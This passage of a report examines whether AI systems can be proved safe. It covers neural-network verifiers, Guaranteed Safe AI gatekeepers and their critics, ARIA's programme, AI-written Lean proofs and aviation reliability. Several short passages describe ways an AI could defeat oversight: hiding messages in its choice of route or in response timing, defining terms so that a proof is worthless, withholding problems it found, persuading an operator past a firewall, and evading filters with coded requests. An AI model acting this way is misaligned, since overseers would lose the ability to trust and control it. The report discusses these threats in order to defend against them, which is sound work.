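Omohundro claims almost the opposite, that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property that actually holds. This guarantee can fail when the axioms leave out part of a system, as in the example of the welded door. It can also fail when the axioms describe a program completely, because the theorem applies only to statements that are true in *every* structure satisfying the axioms.

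The program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture could be safe even if the axioms of arithmetic do not prove that it is. Its code describes it fully, and the axioms determine each step it takes. Suppose that the conjecture is true but the axioms do not prove it. By the completeness theorem, some structure must then satisfy the axioms and contain a counterexample. That counterexample would have to be larger than every ordinary number, because all the ordinary numbers satisfy the conjecture. A real computer counting upwards from 4 would never reach it, so the program would be safe.

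Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is like this, but Pérez-Acle's self-searching program is. Suppose the rulebook certifies exactly the programs that a given set of axioms proves safe. If the axioms never prove an unsafe program safe, the self-searching program is safe even though the axioms cannot prove it. We can prove it by adding an axiom that the original set never proves an unsafe program safe. But someone can then write a new program that searches for proofs from the larger set, and the same problem arises. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rests on the same idea.

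Omohundro's claim does hold for a closed computer with finite memory. A computer with *m* bits has 2ᵐ possible states. A program that has not opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. A complete record of those steps proves that the program never opens the safe. But the record's maximum length doubles with every extra bit of memory, so it soon becomes too long to write down. Pérez-Acle shows that for some programs no reliable checker can do much better. For real computers, then, the problem is the length of the proof, which engineers can often shorten by designing the system around an invariant.

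### Checking a neural network

A trained neural network that turns an input into an output in a fixed number of steps lies outside Rice's theorem, since anyone could in principle check every input. The difficulty is the cost, which a tiny network can illustrate. Many networks use a function called *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Consider

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

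where *x* can be any number from −1 to 1. Suppose the specification says that *y* must never exceed 1.5.

The quickest method, *interval bounds*, calculates the range of each part separately. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−*x*), so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the specification, because it allows for both parts being 1 at once, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

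Splitting on the sign of *x* removes the error. If *x* is positive or zero, the second part is 0 and *y* equals *x*. If *x* is negative, the first part is 0 and *y* equals −*x*. In both cases *y* lies between 0 and 1, so the specification holds. But a larger network may need a split for each ReLU, and *n* ReLUs may need 2ⁿ cases.

Verifiers use tighter bounds to reduce splitting. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is never above the straight line (1 + *x*)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is never above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and gives an upper bound of 1, which proves the specification without splitting. The lines give a tighter bound than the intervals because they include how each part depends on *x*. They are still approximations, so modern tools also split where the bounds are too loose.

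No known method is fast in every case. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed the verifier Reluplex, proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but finding one can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle. A network can encode such a puzzle. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 when the statement "*a* or *b* or not *c*" is false, and 0 when it is true. A network with one such unit for each statement in a puzzle, plus a few more to keep the inputs at 0 or 1, can show whether all the statements are true together. The question about colouring numbers red and blue, whose proof took up 200 terabytes, would fit into a network with a single hidden layer.

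Even so, the worst case may not be typical. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks that give advice in ACAS Xu, a relative of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Each network has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "on" and "off". Hendrycks and Woodside used the same number to show why neural networks are hard to analyse. Checking one property took from seconds to days. Some checks never finished, but many did, because one argument about bounds can rule out a huge number of combinations.

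### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Developers of these tools compare them at an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest one, in which 13 tools faced 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The networks varied greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove or refute |
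|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The controller is stable within a given region |
| Sentence filter | about 4,000 | Every point in a box of numbers representing a sentence gets the right label |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | The advice follows ten rules, such as limits on a score when the other aircraft is distant and slow |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 leaves the label the same |
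| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels leave the label the same |

The tool α,β-CROWN came first, and Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. This gives some support to the hope that AI will reduce the effort verification takes.

There were only 18 questions about the largest network, some of them about changing a single pixel. The transformers are closer in design to language models. To make them easier to verify, their developers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

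Even small changes to small pictures can take a long time to check. Konstantin Kaulen trained several image classifiers with methods meant to make them easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. One network labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly. For 66.0%, the tool proved that the label was correct and would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. A wider network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the tool could prove the same for only 60.3%. It ran out of time on 14.3% of the pictures for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one.

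Kaulen trained another network of the narrower design for changes of up to 8/255. It was only 57.2% accurate, with proofs for 35.5% of the pictures, so stronger guarantees came with lower accuracy. Each proof covers only slight variations of one known picture, so a new photograph needs a new proof. The ACAS Xu rules are more useful in this respect because each covers a whole range of flight situations.

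These proofs also have gaps. Many tools reason about exact numbers, while computers round them, so the organisers made special rules for violations smaller than 0.0001. The tools may also contain bugs, so the organisers include puzzles with known answers to catch mistakes. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that the organisers can try, but a tool that reports a proof doesn't have to supply anything a separate program could check. People who rely on the proof therefore have to trust the tool.

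### Shorter proofs through understanding

A verifier treats a network as arithmetic, but people who understood how the network worked might find a much shorter proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are about 16.8 million lists, few enough to check them all. Checking every list quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

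The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Each proof guaranteed a minimum accuracy for the network. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked, and more faithful explanations gave higher minimums. The biggest difficulty was the part of the network that no explanation covered. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 small terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the terms will mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 10. ARC's looser arguments, which presume independence, might avoid this problem, but they give an estimate instead of a guarantee.

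Even very small networks can be hard to explain. In 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers, but despite considerable effort they had not fully understood a 432-parameter network that does the same for ten numbers. A proof does not always need this much understanding, as the ACAS Xu results show. But researchers are still very far from being able to use explanations to shorten proofs about language models.

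### Can anyone write down what "safe" means?

Hendrycks and Woodside stress that a neural network spreads each function over many parts. This makes a proof harder to find, but it does not by itself make safe behaviour impossible to specify. The ACAS Xu networks also spread their work over many neurons, but nobody had to locate the concept of a collision inside them because the rules cover only inputs and outputs. These are numbers with a physical meaning, such as distance and speed.

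Spread-out concepts matter more when the specification refers to a network's internal activity. To prove that a language model never forms an intention to deceive, someone would first have to identify the pattern of activity that counts as such an intention, and show that the model could not deceive people in some other way. If the concept is spread over many partial ones, there may be no clear boundary between the activity that counts and the activity that doesn't.

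Even a specification that covers only inputs and outputs is hard to write for language. The competition's sentence filter is a good attempt. One version is meant to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The developers generated many rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box that contained all of their points. A verifier then tries to prove that the filter recognises every point in the box.

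A successful proof covers any rewording whose numbers fall inside the box, including rewordings that nobody generated. A user's wording may still fall outside the box, and the box may include sentences that mean something else. The proof also covers only the small filter, not the language model that produces the numbers.

Another approach is to use a neural network as part of the specification. One of the competition's networks generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tools have to show that the estimate is close to the request. A proof shows that the two networks agree, so it would still be valid if both made the same mistake and the picture showed a vehicle at the wrong distance, or no vehicle at all. A specification that relied on a network to judge whether text is dangerous would have the same weakness.

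People can write exact rules about text if the rules are narrow enough. For example, a company could forbid its AI model to print a certain password. The model could obey that rule and still reveal the password by spelling it backwards or describing each letter. A rule about actions, such as which files a program may open, can be much easier to write.

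## Can an AI system's actions be proved safe before they are taken?

An AI system that runs a chemical plant may be far too large to verify, but each instruction it sends to a valve is short and exact. Engineers could put a much simpler program between the two and let an instruction through only if it comes with evidence that carrying it out is safe. Seventeen researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a family of designs based on this idea, which they called *Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components:

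- A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen in the world if the AI system took a given action.
- A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides evidence, such as a proof, that the action meets the specification according to the world model.

A rule such as "never open valve 3" concerns only the AI system's output, so engineers can check it without knowing any chemistry. "Never let the tank burst" concerns an outcome, so they also need a model of how the valves affect the pressure. Even then, they don't need to understand the AI system that proposed the action.

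Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
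| Safety specification (0–7) | None | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated tests that use the system's internal states to look for failures | A proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider only the top three levels of verifier strong enough, but a high level for one component can't make up for a low level for another. If the world model is a neural network trained to imitate the plant, a flawless proof about the model may still be wrong about the plant wherever the model imitates it inaccurately.

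### Three kinds of guarantee

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of the plan by one of the seventeen, distinguishes three kinds of guarantee. One is a yes-or-no proof, for example that two pumps never run at the same time. Another is a proved bound on a probability, for example that a tank has at most a 1% chance of getting hotter than 15°C while in use.

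The third kind holds only in the limit. A proof shows that a program's estimate of the probability of harm will approach a correct bound if the program runs for long enough. Suppose a program estimates how often a delivery drone will crash by simulating successive flights, changing the conditions slightly each time. Storms affect 2% of flights, half of those flights crash, and no others do, so the correct answer is 1%. If the program starts in calm weather and has not yet reached a storm, its estimate is 0. It will reach the storms eventually, but an engineer who needs an answer today cannot tell whether it already has.

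Andrew Dickson complained in a 2024 essay that most supporters of the plan promise failure rates of zero, when rough estimates would be a much more reasonable aim. Ammann quotes the essay and calls this a false choice, because a proved bound of 1% on the failure rate is neither a promise of zero nor a rough estimate. She is right that such a bound would be a third option, but it would still depend on the probabilities in the world model, which people usually have to estimate.

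### A car that must stop in time

A world model can support a proof without being exact. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. Its brakes slow it at a rate between 4 and 8 m/s², depending on the tyres, the load and the road, and nobody knows the exact value. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* stops after a distance of

*v*² / 2*a*

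The stopping distance is 400/8, or 50 metres, with the weakest braking and 400/16, or 25 metres, with the strongest. Every braking rate in between gives a distance in between, so the car stops within 50 metres whatever the exact rate is.

The rate can even change during the stop, for example when the car crosses a wet patch. For every metre the car travels, the square of its speed falls by 2*a*, which is at least 8. The square starts at 400, so it reaches zero within 50 metres.

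This is a sound over-approximation, because the model includes every rate of braking the car has and some it may never have. Ammann explains the idea by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without giving the exact temperature.

A gatekeeper that checks the car's actions could use this result once a second. Suppose a lorry has stopped 80 metres ahead and the AI driver proposes to keep the same speed. The gatekeeper allows this because one second later the car will be 60 metres from the lorry and still able to stop. If the AI driver then proposes the same action again, the gatekeeper blocks it, because the car would end up only 40 metres away, too close to be sure of stopping. The gatekeeper brakes immediately instead, and the car stops at least 10 metres short of the lorry. On a good road the car could have stopped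 within 25 metres, so it sometimes brakes earlier than it needs to.

Now suppose there is ice on the road and the brakes slow the car at only 1 m/s². The car then needs 200 metres to stop. If it starts braking 60 metres from the lorry, it will hit the lorry at about 60 kilometres an hour. The proof contains no mistake, but its model does not include ice.

Engineers could widen the model to allow any braking rate from 1 to 8 m/s². To be sure of stopping within 50 metres, the car would then have to drive at no more than 10 m/s, even in summer. If they also allowed for a road with no grip at all, they could not prove any speed safe. The model therefore has to be wide enough to include whatever actually happens, but narrow enough that some useful action is still provably safe. Much of the dispute about Guaranteed Safe AI is about how often a model can meet both conditions.

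### Can anyone build good enough world models?

Dickson doubts that people can model the most serious threats. He points out that engineers verified the onboard software of the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this gave no guarantee about the landing. Ammann replies that a model can often leave out small-scale detail. When Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, the hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball. Three springs added to the simulation imitated this well enough for the robot to beat most human players. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody proved a limit on how far the springs could differ from the real rubber. The example therefore shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can support a guarantee.

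Both sides also discuss machines that make DNA, which someone could use to produce a dangerous virus. According to Ammann, Dickson argued that predicting how harmful a virus is would take a molecular simulation of an entire human body. Ammann suggests asking only whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. Scientists would model each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect people. Because the test is an over-approximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that this is beyond current capabilities. Even a perfect version would miss a virus that destroys crops, unless someone added that harm to the specification.

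The software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that verifying whether DNA is safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed verifying DNA's safety. They wanted a machine that provably makes only sequences on a list approved by, for example, a biosafety board. This is much easier to prove, because the proof is about the machine, and the experts who write the list deal with the biology. However, Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro, also imagine an AI system that verifies whether each sequence's risk is below a set limit, so the critics had some basis for their reading of the plan.

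Dickson also objects that a proof about the physical world needs detailed and complete data about its starting state. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need such data. In the car example, if the speedometer could be wrong by 1 metre per second, the true speed might be 21, and the stopping distance would be at most 441/8, or about 55 metres, which is only 5 metres more. But in some systems small errors grow quickly. If the uncertainty in a temperature doubles every day, a range of a tenth of a degree becomes about 100 degrees wide after ten days, and the guarantee is useless. Ammann says the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaotic behaviour of this kind.

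Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because anyone who reads that the brakes always manage 4 m/s² can ask about ice, whereas the same assumption would be very hard to spot inside a neural network. But the model doesn't show whether the brakes would manage that on ice, so someone still has to ask what could go wrong.

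### Short horizons and a way back

Dickson expects that people will at best get guarantees for short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that shows why length matters. If a world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps should really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. ε comes from people's experience with the model, so the result is partly an estimate even when the proof is correct.

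Ammann thinks short guarantees can still be very useful. An AI system might be allowed to act for only an hour, then have to stop or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another hour. She also describes the *black-box simplex architecture*, which combines an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier only has to show that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next step or two, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. The gatekeeper in the car works this way, checking each second that the car could still stop rather than predicting the whole journey.

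This works only if the system can return to a safe state. A car can usually do so by stopping, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Some actions, such as sending an email or releasing a virus, can't be reversed, so the proof has to cover everything that might follow from them.

Supporters also want a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares what the world model predicts with what happens. If the car brakes gently and slows at only 1 m/s², the monitor can detect that the model is wrong and make the car drive more slowly. But if the car first meets ice while braking hard, the warning comes too late. An engineer who has thought of ice can have the monitor check for freezing temperatures, but conditions that no one anticipated are harder to detect early.

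In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because a guarantee depends on the world model being right, and a monitor helps to check whether it is. But his remark does show that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for a system that needs a monitor in case the guarantee fails. One researcher who works on the approach made a similar complaint.

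A very capable AI system could also hide something dangerous in a solution that passes every check. Suppose a company asks for the shortest delivery route and 1,024 routes are equally short. The AI system's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, enough to spell two letters, and many such choices could carry a message to someone outside. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, which reveals at most one bit. A reader pointed out that the time the AI system takes to answer could also carry information. The seL4 proofs don't cover timing either.

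### Who would accept the limits?

Ammann doubts that the approach is promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. She also thinks it is less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. For example, if each of a million households independently has a 1% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, the number that do will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300. A model of the power grid can use that range without predicting what any one household will do. But averaging cannot be used to predict whether an AI system will persuade a particular engineer to switch off an alarm.

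Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for people by listing what they might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. If the list includes everything people could do, there may be no action that can be proved safe, as with the pilots who might ignore collision warnings. Their examples of possible uses include household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate. Ammann is more cautious in her own list, which names electricity grids, supply chains and research processes. She describes Guaranteed Safe AI as a way to contain and use an AI system that may be too dangerous to deal with directly, not as a way to give it good intentions.

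Hatfield-Dodds was frustrated that supporters point to well-understood, closed domains to argue that the plan is feasible, but point to the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. He called the plan "vaporware", a product that is advertised but never delivered, and asked for a demonstration. He also doubted that anyone could build over-approximations narrow enough to be useful. Another reader thought "vaporware" was unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and several projects that would test it had only recently received funding.

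Competition is another difficulty. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that companies that gave up machine learning would fall behind, because ordinary software will not beat it at what it does best. He also considered it unstable to build AI systems that only answer questions, because anyone can turn one into an agent with a short loop that prompts it for the next action and carries out the answer. Omohundro replied that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a neural network can find solutions by any method as long as a gatekeeper checks the proof before a solution affects the world.

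That is a good answer for tasks people can specify formally, but one reader asked how much economically valuable work consists of such tasks. If the share is small, companies will have a strong incentive to bypass the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper also protects only the machines that have one. Omohundro fears that AI systems small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to do harm, so he wants to protect the infrastructure they could attack.

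### When AI writes the proofs

The plan would need many proofs, and until recently each one took experts a lot of work. Ammann reported that AI systems had gone from solving 26% of miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, to solving 63% in about a year. AI systems have since begun working on research problems.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems. OpenAI said that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, in a statement Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The AI model that found the solutions then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Quartz reports that the Lean proofs contain no gaps. In September, OpenAI announced a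 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. OpenAI says its AI model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, after giving an AI model about 4,000 problems (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). The next day it withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, and it corrected or clarified fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard found a formally verified proof for only one of the thirty manuscripts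 he looked at in his field. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expected most results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The withdrawals are a good argument for formal proof. People had to find the sign error after publication, whereas a proof checker rejects a step that doesn't follow, however convincing it looks. The checker's result also doesn't depend on how often the AI model failed before it succeeded. But anyone planning to depend on such a model needs to know how often it fails, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve.

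A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Epoch AI, a research organisation, made a test for AI systems from 68 open problems written in Lean. AI wrote 18 of the statements, and Epoch AI warns that they may contain errors. GasStationManager (2026), in *Updates*, writes that many newcomers to Lean may not know the risks of trusting an AI-written proof just because Lean accepts the file. For example, an AI system asked to prove that a program never opens a safe might, if it also writes the definitions, define "open" so that nothing counts as opening. The theorem would then be true but worthless. GasStationManager recommends keeping the statements in a separate file and using other tools to check that the proof proves them.

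The evidence about verified software is much thinner than the evidence about mathematics. The specification of a large program can run to thousands of lines, while a mathematical statement may take only a few. In the 2010s the American defence agency DARPA showed that verified components, including seL4, could withstand determined attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But people wrote those proofs, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system. In May 2026 Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, an official plan for a British research programme, that AI agents now produce software much faster than anyone can verify it. She cites an AI model that rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists by itself, a job that might take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If every line needed as much proof as a line of seL4, verifying that toolkit would take nearly 370,000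 lines of proof. AI systems may well be able to write that much proof before long, but the toolkit is evidence only that they can write the program.

### Do models and specifications become cheaper too?

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving, but doubted that it would help enough with the earlier and harder work of modelling the world and writing specifications. He argued that if this work takes an AI system far more intelligent than people, the help will come too late.

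Ammann expects much less advanced AI to be enough. An AI assistant could suggest parts of a world model, look for contradictions and describe cases that would surprise the people writing it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that it could find situations in which two proposed specifications give different answers, so that people only have to choose between them. These uses are realistic. A question such as "What if there is ice?" may save months of work, and an engineer can see that it is a good question without trusting the assistant. But the assistant can't show that no problems are left, and a malicious AI system might not report one it had found. Partly for this reason, Ammann doesn't want to automate modelling completely and wants people to be able to check every model.

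Other parts of the work will probably still take people a lot of effort. Someone has to measure how well the car brakes on ice, and someone has to decide whether fewer crashes justify slower traffic. SAILS, a project in the British programme, is developing AI tools for the supply of medicines. Its team built mathematical models of the supply chain and interviewed more than 80 people who work in it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. AI could write up such models faster, but it couldn't learn from documents what nobody had written down.

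So the effort required will probably fall unevenly. Proving is getting easier fastest, and models and specifications are getting easier to write, but finding out whether they are right remains slow. Similarly, according to Ammann's 2026 plan, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them as proving scales up, so part of the programme aims to help people understand and check these.

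### ARIA changes course

The programme is the largest test of these ideas described so far in this report. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, gave it £59 million and made David Dalrymple its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers.

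In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had also come to think it more likely than not that no team would be selected. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to the programme's other main project, an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs.

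ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes. The funding was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Projects from the first round could finish, and a few might get extensions. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director.

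Ammann's May 2026 plan keeps the toolkit and the long-term aim of verifying physical systems such as power grids, but starts with cybersecurity. One reason Ammann gives is the speed of AI progress. The other is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control centres.

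Both sides can find support in these changes. ARIA stopped paying for specialised AI because it expected general AI to become good at this work anyway, as supporters of proof had predicted. But it also moved towards software, where a model can match the real system most closely, and away from the physical systems that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds had doubted anyone could model. ARIA didn't say the modelling had failed, so the change doesn't prove them right, but it does mean the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for will probably come first from software. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

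A verified firewall could protect a power station from a hostile AI system even if nobody knew what the system was trying to do. But if the system persuaded an operator to let it in, the firewall would no longer protect the station, even though it still met its specification.

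## What justifies trust in a system that cannot be proved safe?

Nobody has proved that an airliner is safe. Yet technical faults cause so few crashes that we can infer an airliner's critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this through tests before the first flight would have taken hundreds of thousands of years. In *Rational accidents*, John Downer (2023) argues that engineers can't know enough about a machine in advance to anticipate every failure. He says airliners became reliable because engineers kept learning from how the aircraft performed in use.

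### How airliners became reliable

Suppose engineers want a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours. They need theories, tests and models that account for whatever might go wrong in that time, such as rare weather or an odd combination of inputs. To reach 100,000 hours, they also have to account for conditions ten times as rare, and reaching a billion hours takes four more such steps. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls this the "march of nines", because each step adds a nine to a figure such as 99.99%. Each step makes it more likely that the engineers' models leave out something important.

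According to Downer, the aviation industry calculated whatever it could and then spent decades reducing the remaining uncertainty by investigating crashes and near misses. Companies had to accept findings that they were at fault. They also had to keep their designs stable, because experience with one design is a poor guide to a very different one. This meant delaying or giving up new materials and technologies that promised an advantage over competitors.

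In 1988 a large part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Many small cracks had joined up, and the tear grew far beyond what the designers had expected. Downer (2010) uses this case in *Anatomy of a Disaster* to argue that some accidents are unavoidable. He calls them *rational accidents* because they come from beliefs that were reasonable but wrong. The industry still learned from this one and began inspecting ageing aircraft more closely.

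Other failures are avoidable. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9, apparently because somebody had left out bolts. Ordinary checks should catch such a mistake. Downer saw it as a sign that Boeing's culture was getting worse, though he warned against concluding too much from a few cases. Culture matters in his account because rules can't settle everything. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but somebody still has to judge whether a design counts as new.

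AI companies can collect experience much faster than airlines. A model that holds ten million conversations a day reaches three billion in 300 days. If nobody saw a certain failure in those conversations, the 3/*n* rule would put its rate below one in a billion, provided people would have noticed it and future conversations resembled past ones. But companies often replace a model within months, and the next one may fail in new ways. To follow aviation's example, a company would have to hold back improvements that its competitors were already selling.

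### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than their work would suggest, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, anyone on deck, however junior, can stop a landing. People watch each other's work and have enough spare time to help. The researchers thought this duplication was one reason for the good record, and criticised managers who would remove it to save money.

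Such organisations also try to learn from incidents that harmed nobody. In *Close Calls*, Carl Macrae studied how investigators at five large airlines and two safety agencies do this. A review published by the London School of Economics credits such work with making flying safer decade after decade.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this optimism against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The military had money, discipline, backup systems and strong reasons to avoid an accident, but Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for a saboteur and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

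Sagan also doubted that organisations learn as well as the Berkeley researchers hoped, because people hide mistakes that could harm their careers, and leaders would rather blame an operator than a system they designed. The Berkeley research can't settle this dispute, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and so can't show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Sagan's cases don't settle it either, since none led to a nuclear explosion and his critics can say that the precautions worked.

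### Layers that fail together

Organisations that can't make one safeguard perfect often use several. Suppose a company trains an AI model to refuse dangerous requests, runs a filter over its answers and has staff review suspicious conversations. If each layer misses 1% of dangerous requests, and the misses are independent, the probability that a request gets past all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

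or one in a million. Now suppose that one dangerous request in a thousand is in a code that none of the three layers can recognise. For the other requests, the layers work as before. The probability becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

The combined defence is now about a thousand times worse, although each layer has barely changed. Adding a fourth layer that also can't decode the requests would make almost no difference, while a tool that recognised half of the coded requests would cut the number getting through by nearly half. The result also depends on dangerous requests arriving at random, but attackers who discovered the code would use it every time.

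Engineers have relied on this kind of multiplication since the 1950s because it lets them claim a reliability far higher than they could measure. It assumes that parts fail independently, and *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes accidents in which they did not. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, though the crew restarted them and landed safely. The industry had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 an engine exploded on a DC-10, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff had left a seal out of the oil lines of all three engines.

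Adding a spare can even increase the danger. In an example of Downer's, each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on a single engine. Each engine therefore has a 1% chance of exploding and a 9% chance of failing quietly. With *n* independent engines, the probability of losing the aircraft is

1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

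The first two terms give the chance of at least one explosion, and the last gives the chance that every engine fails without exploding. The total is 2.8% for two engines and 3.9% for four. The extra engines almost eliminate the risk of losing all power, but they nearly double the risk of an explosion. Boeing has used this reasoning, with very different figures, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines.

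One way to make layers more independent is to build them differently. *N-version programming* does this by taking a majority vote among separately written programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 separately written versions of a program failed independently. Jack Ganssle, who writes about software engineering, reports that each version went through a million tests and that many failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

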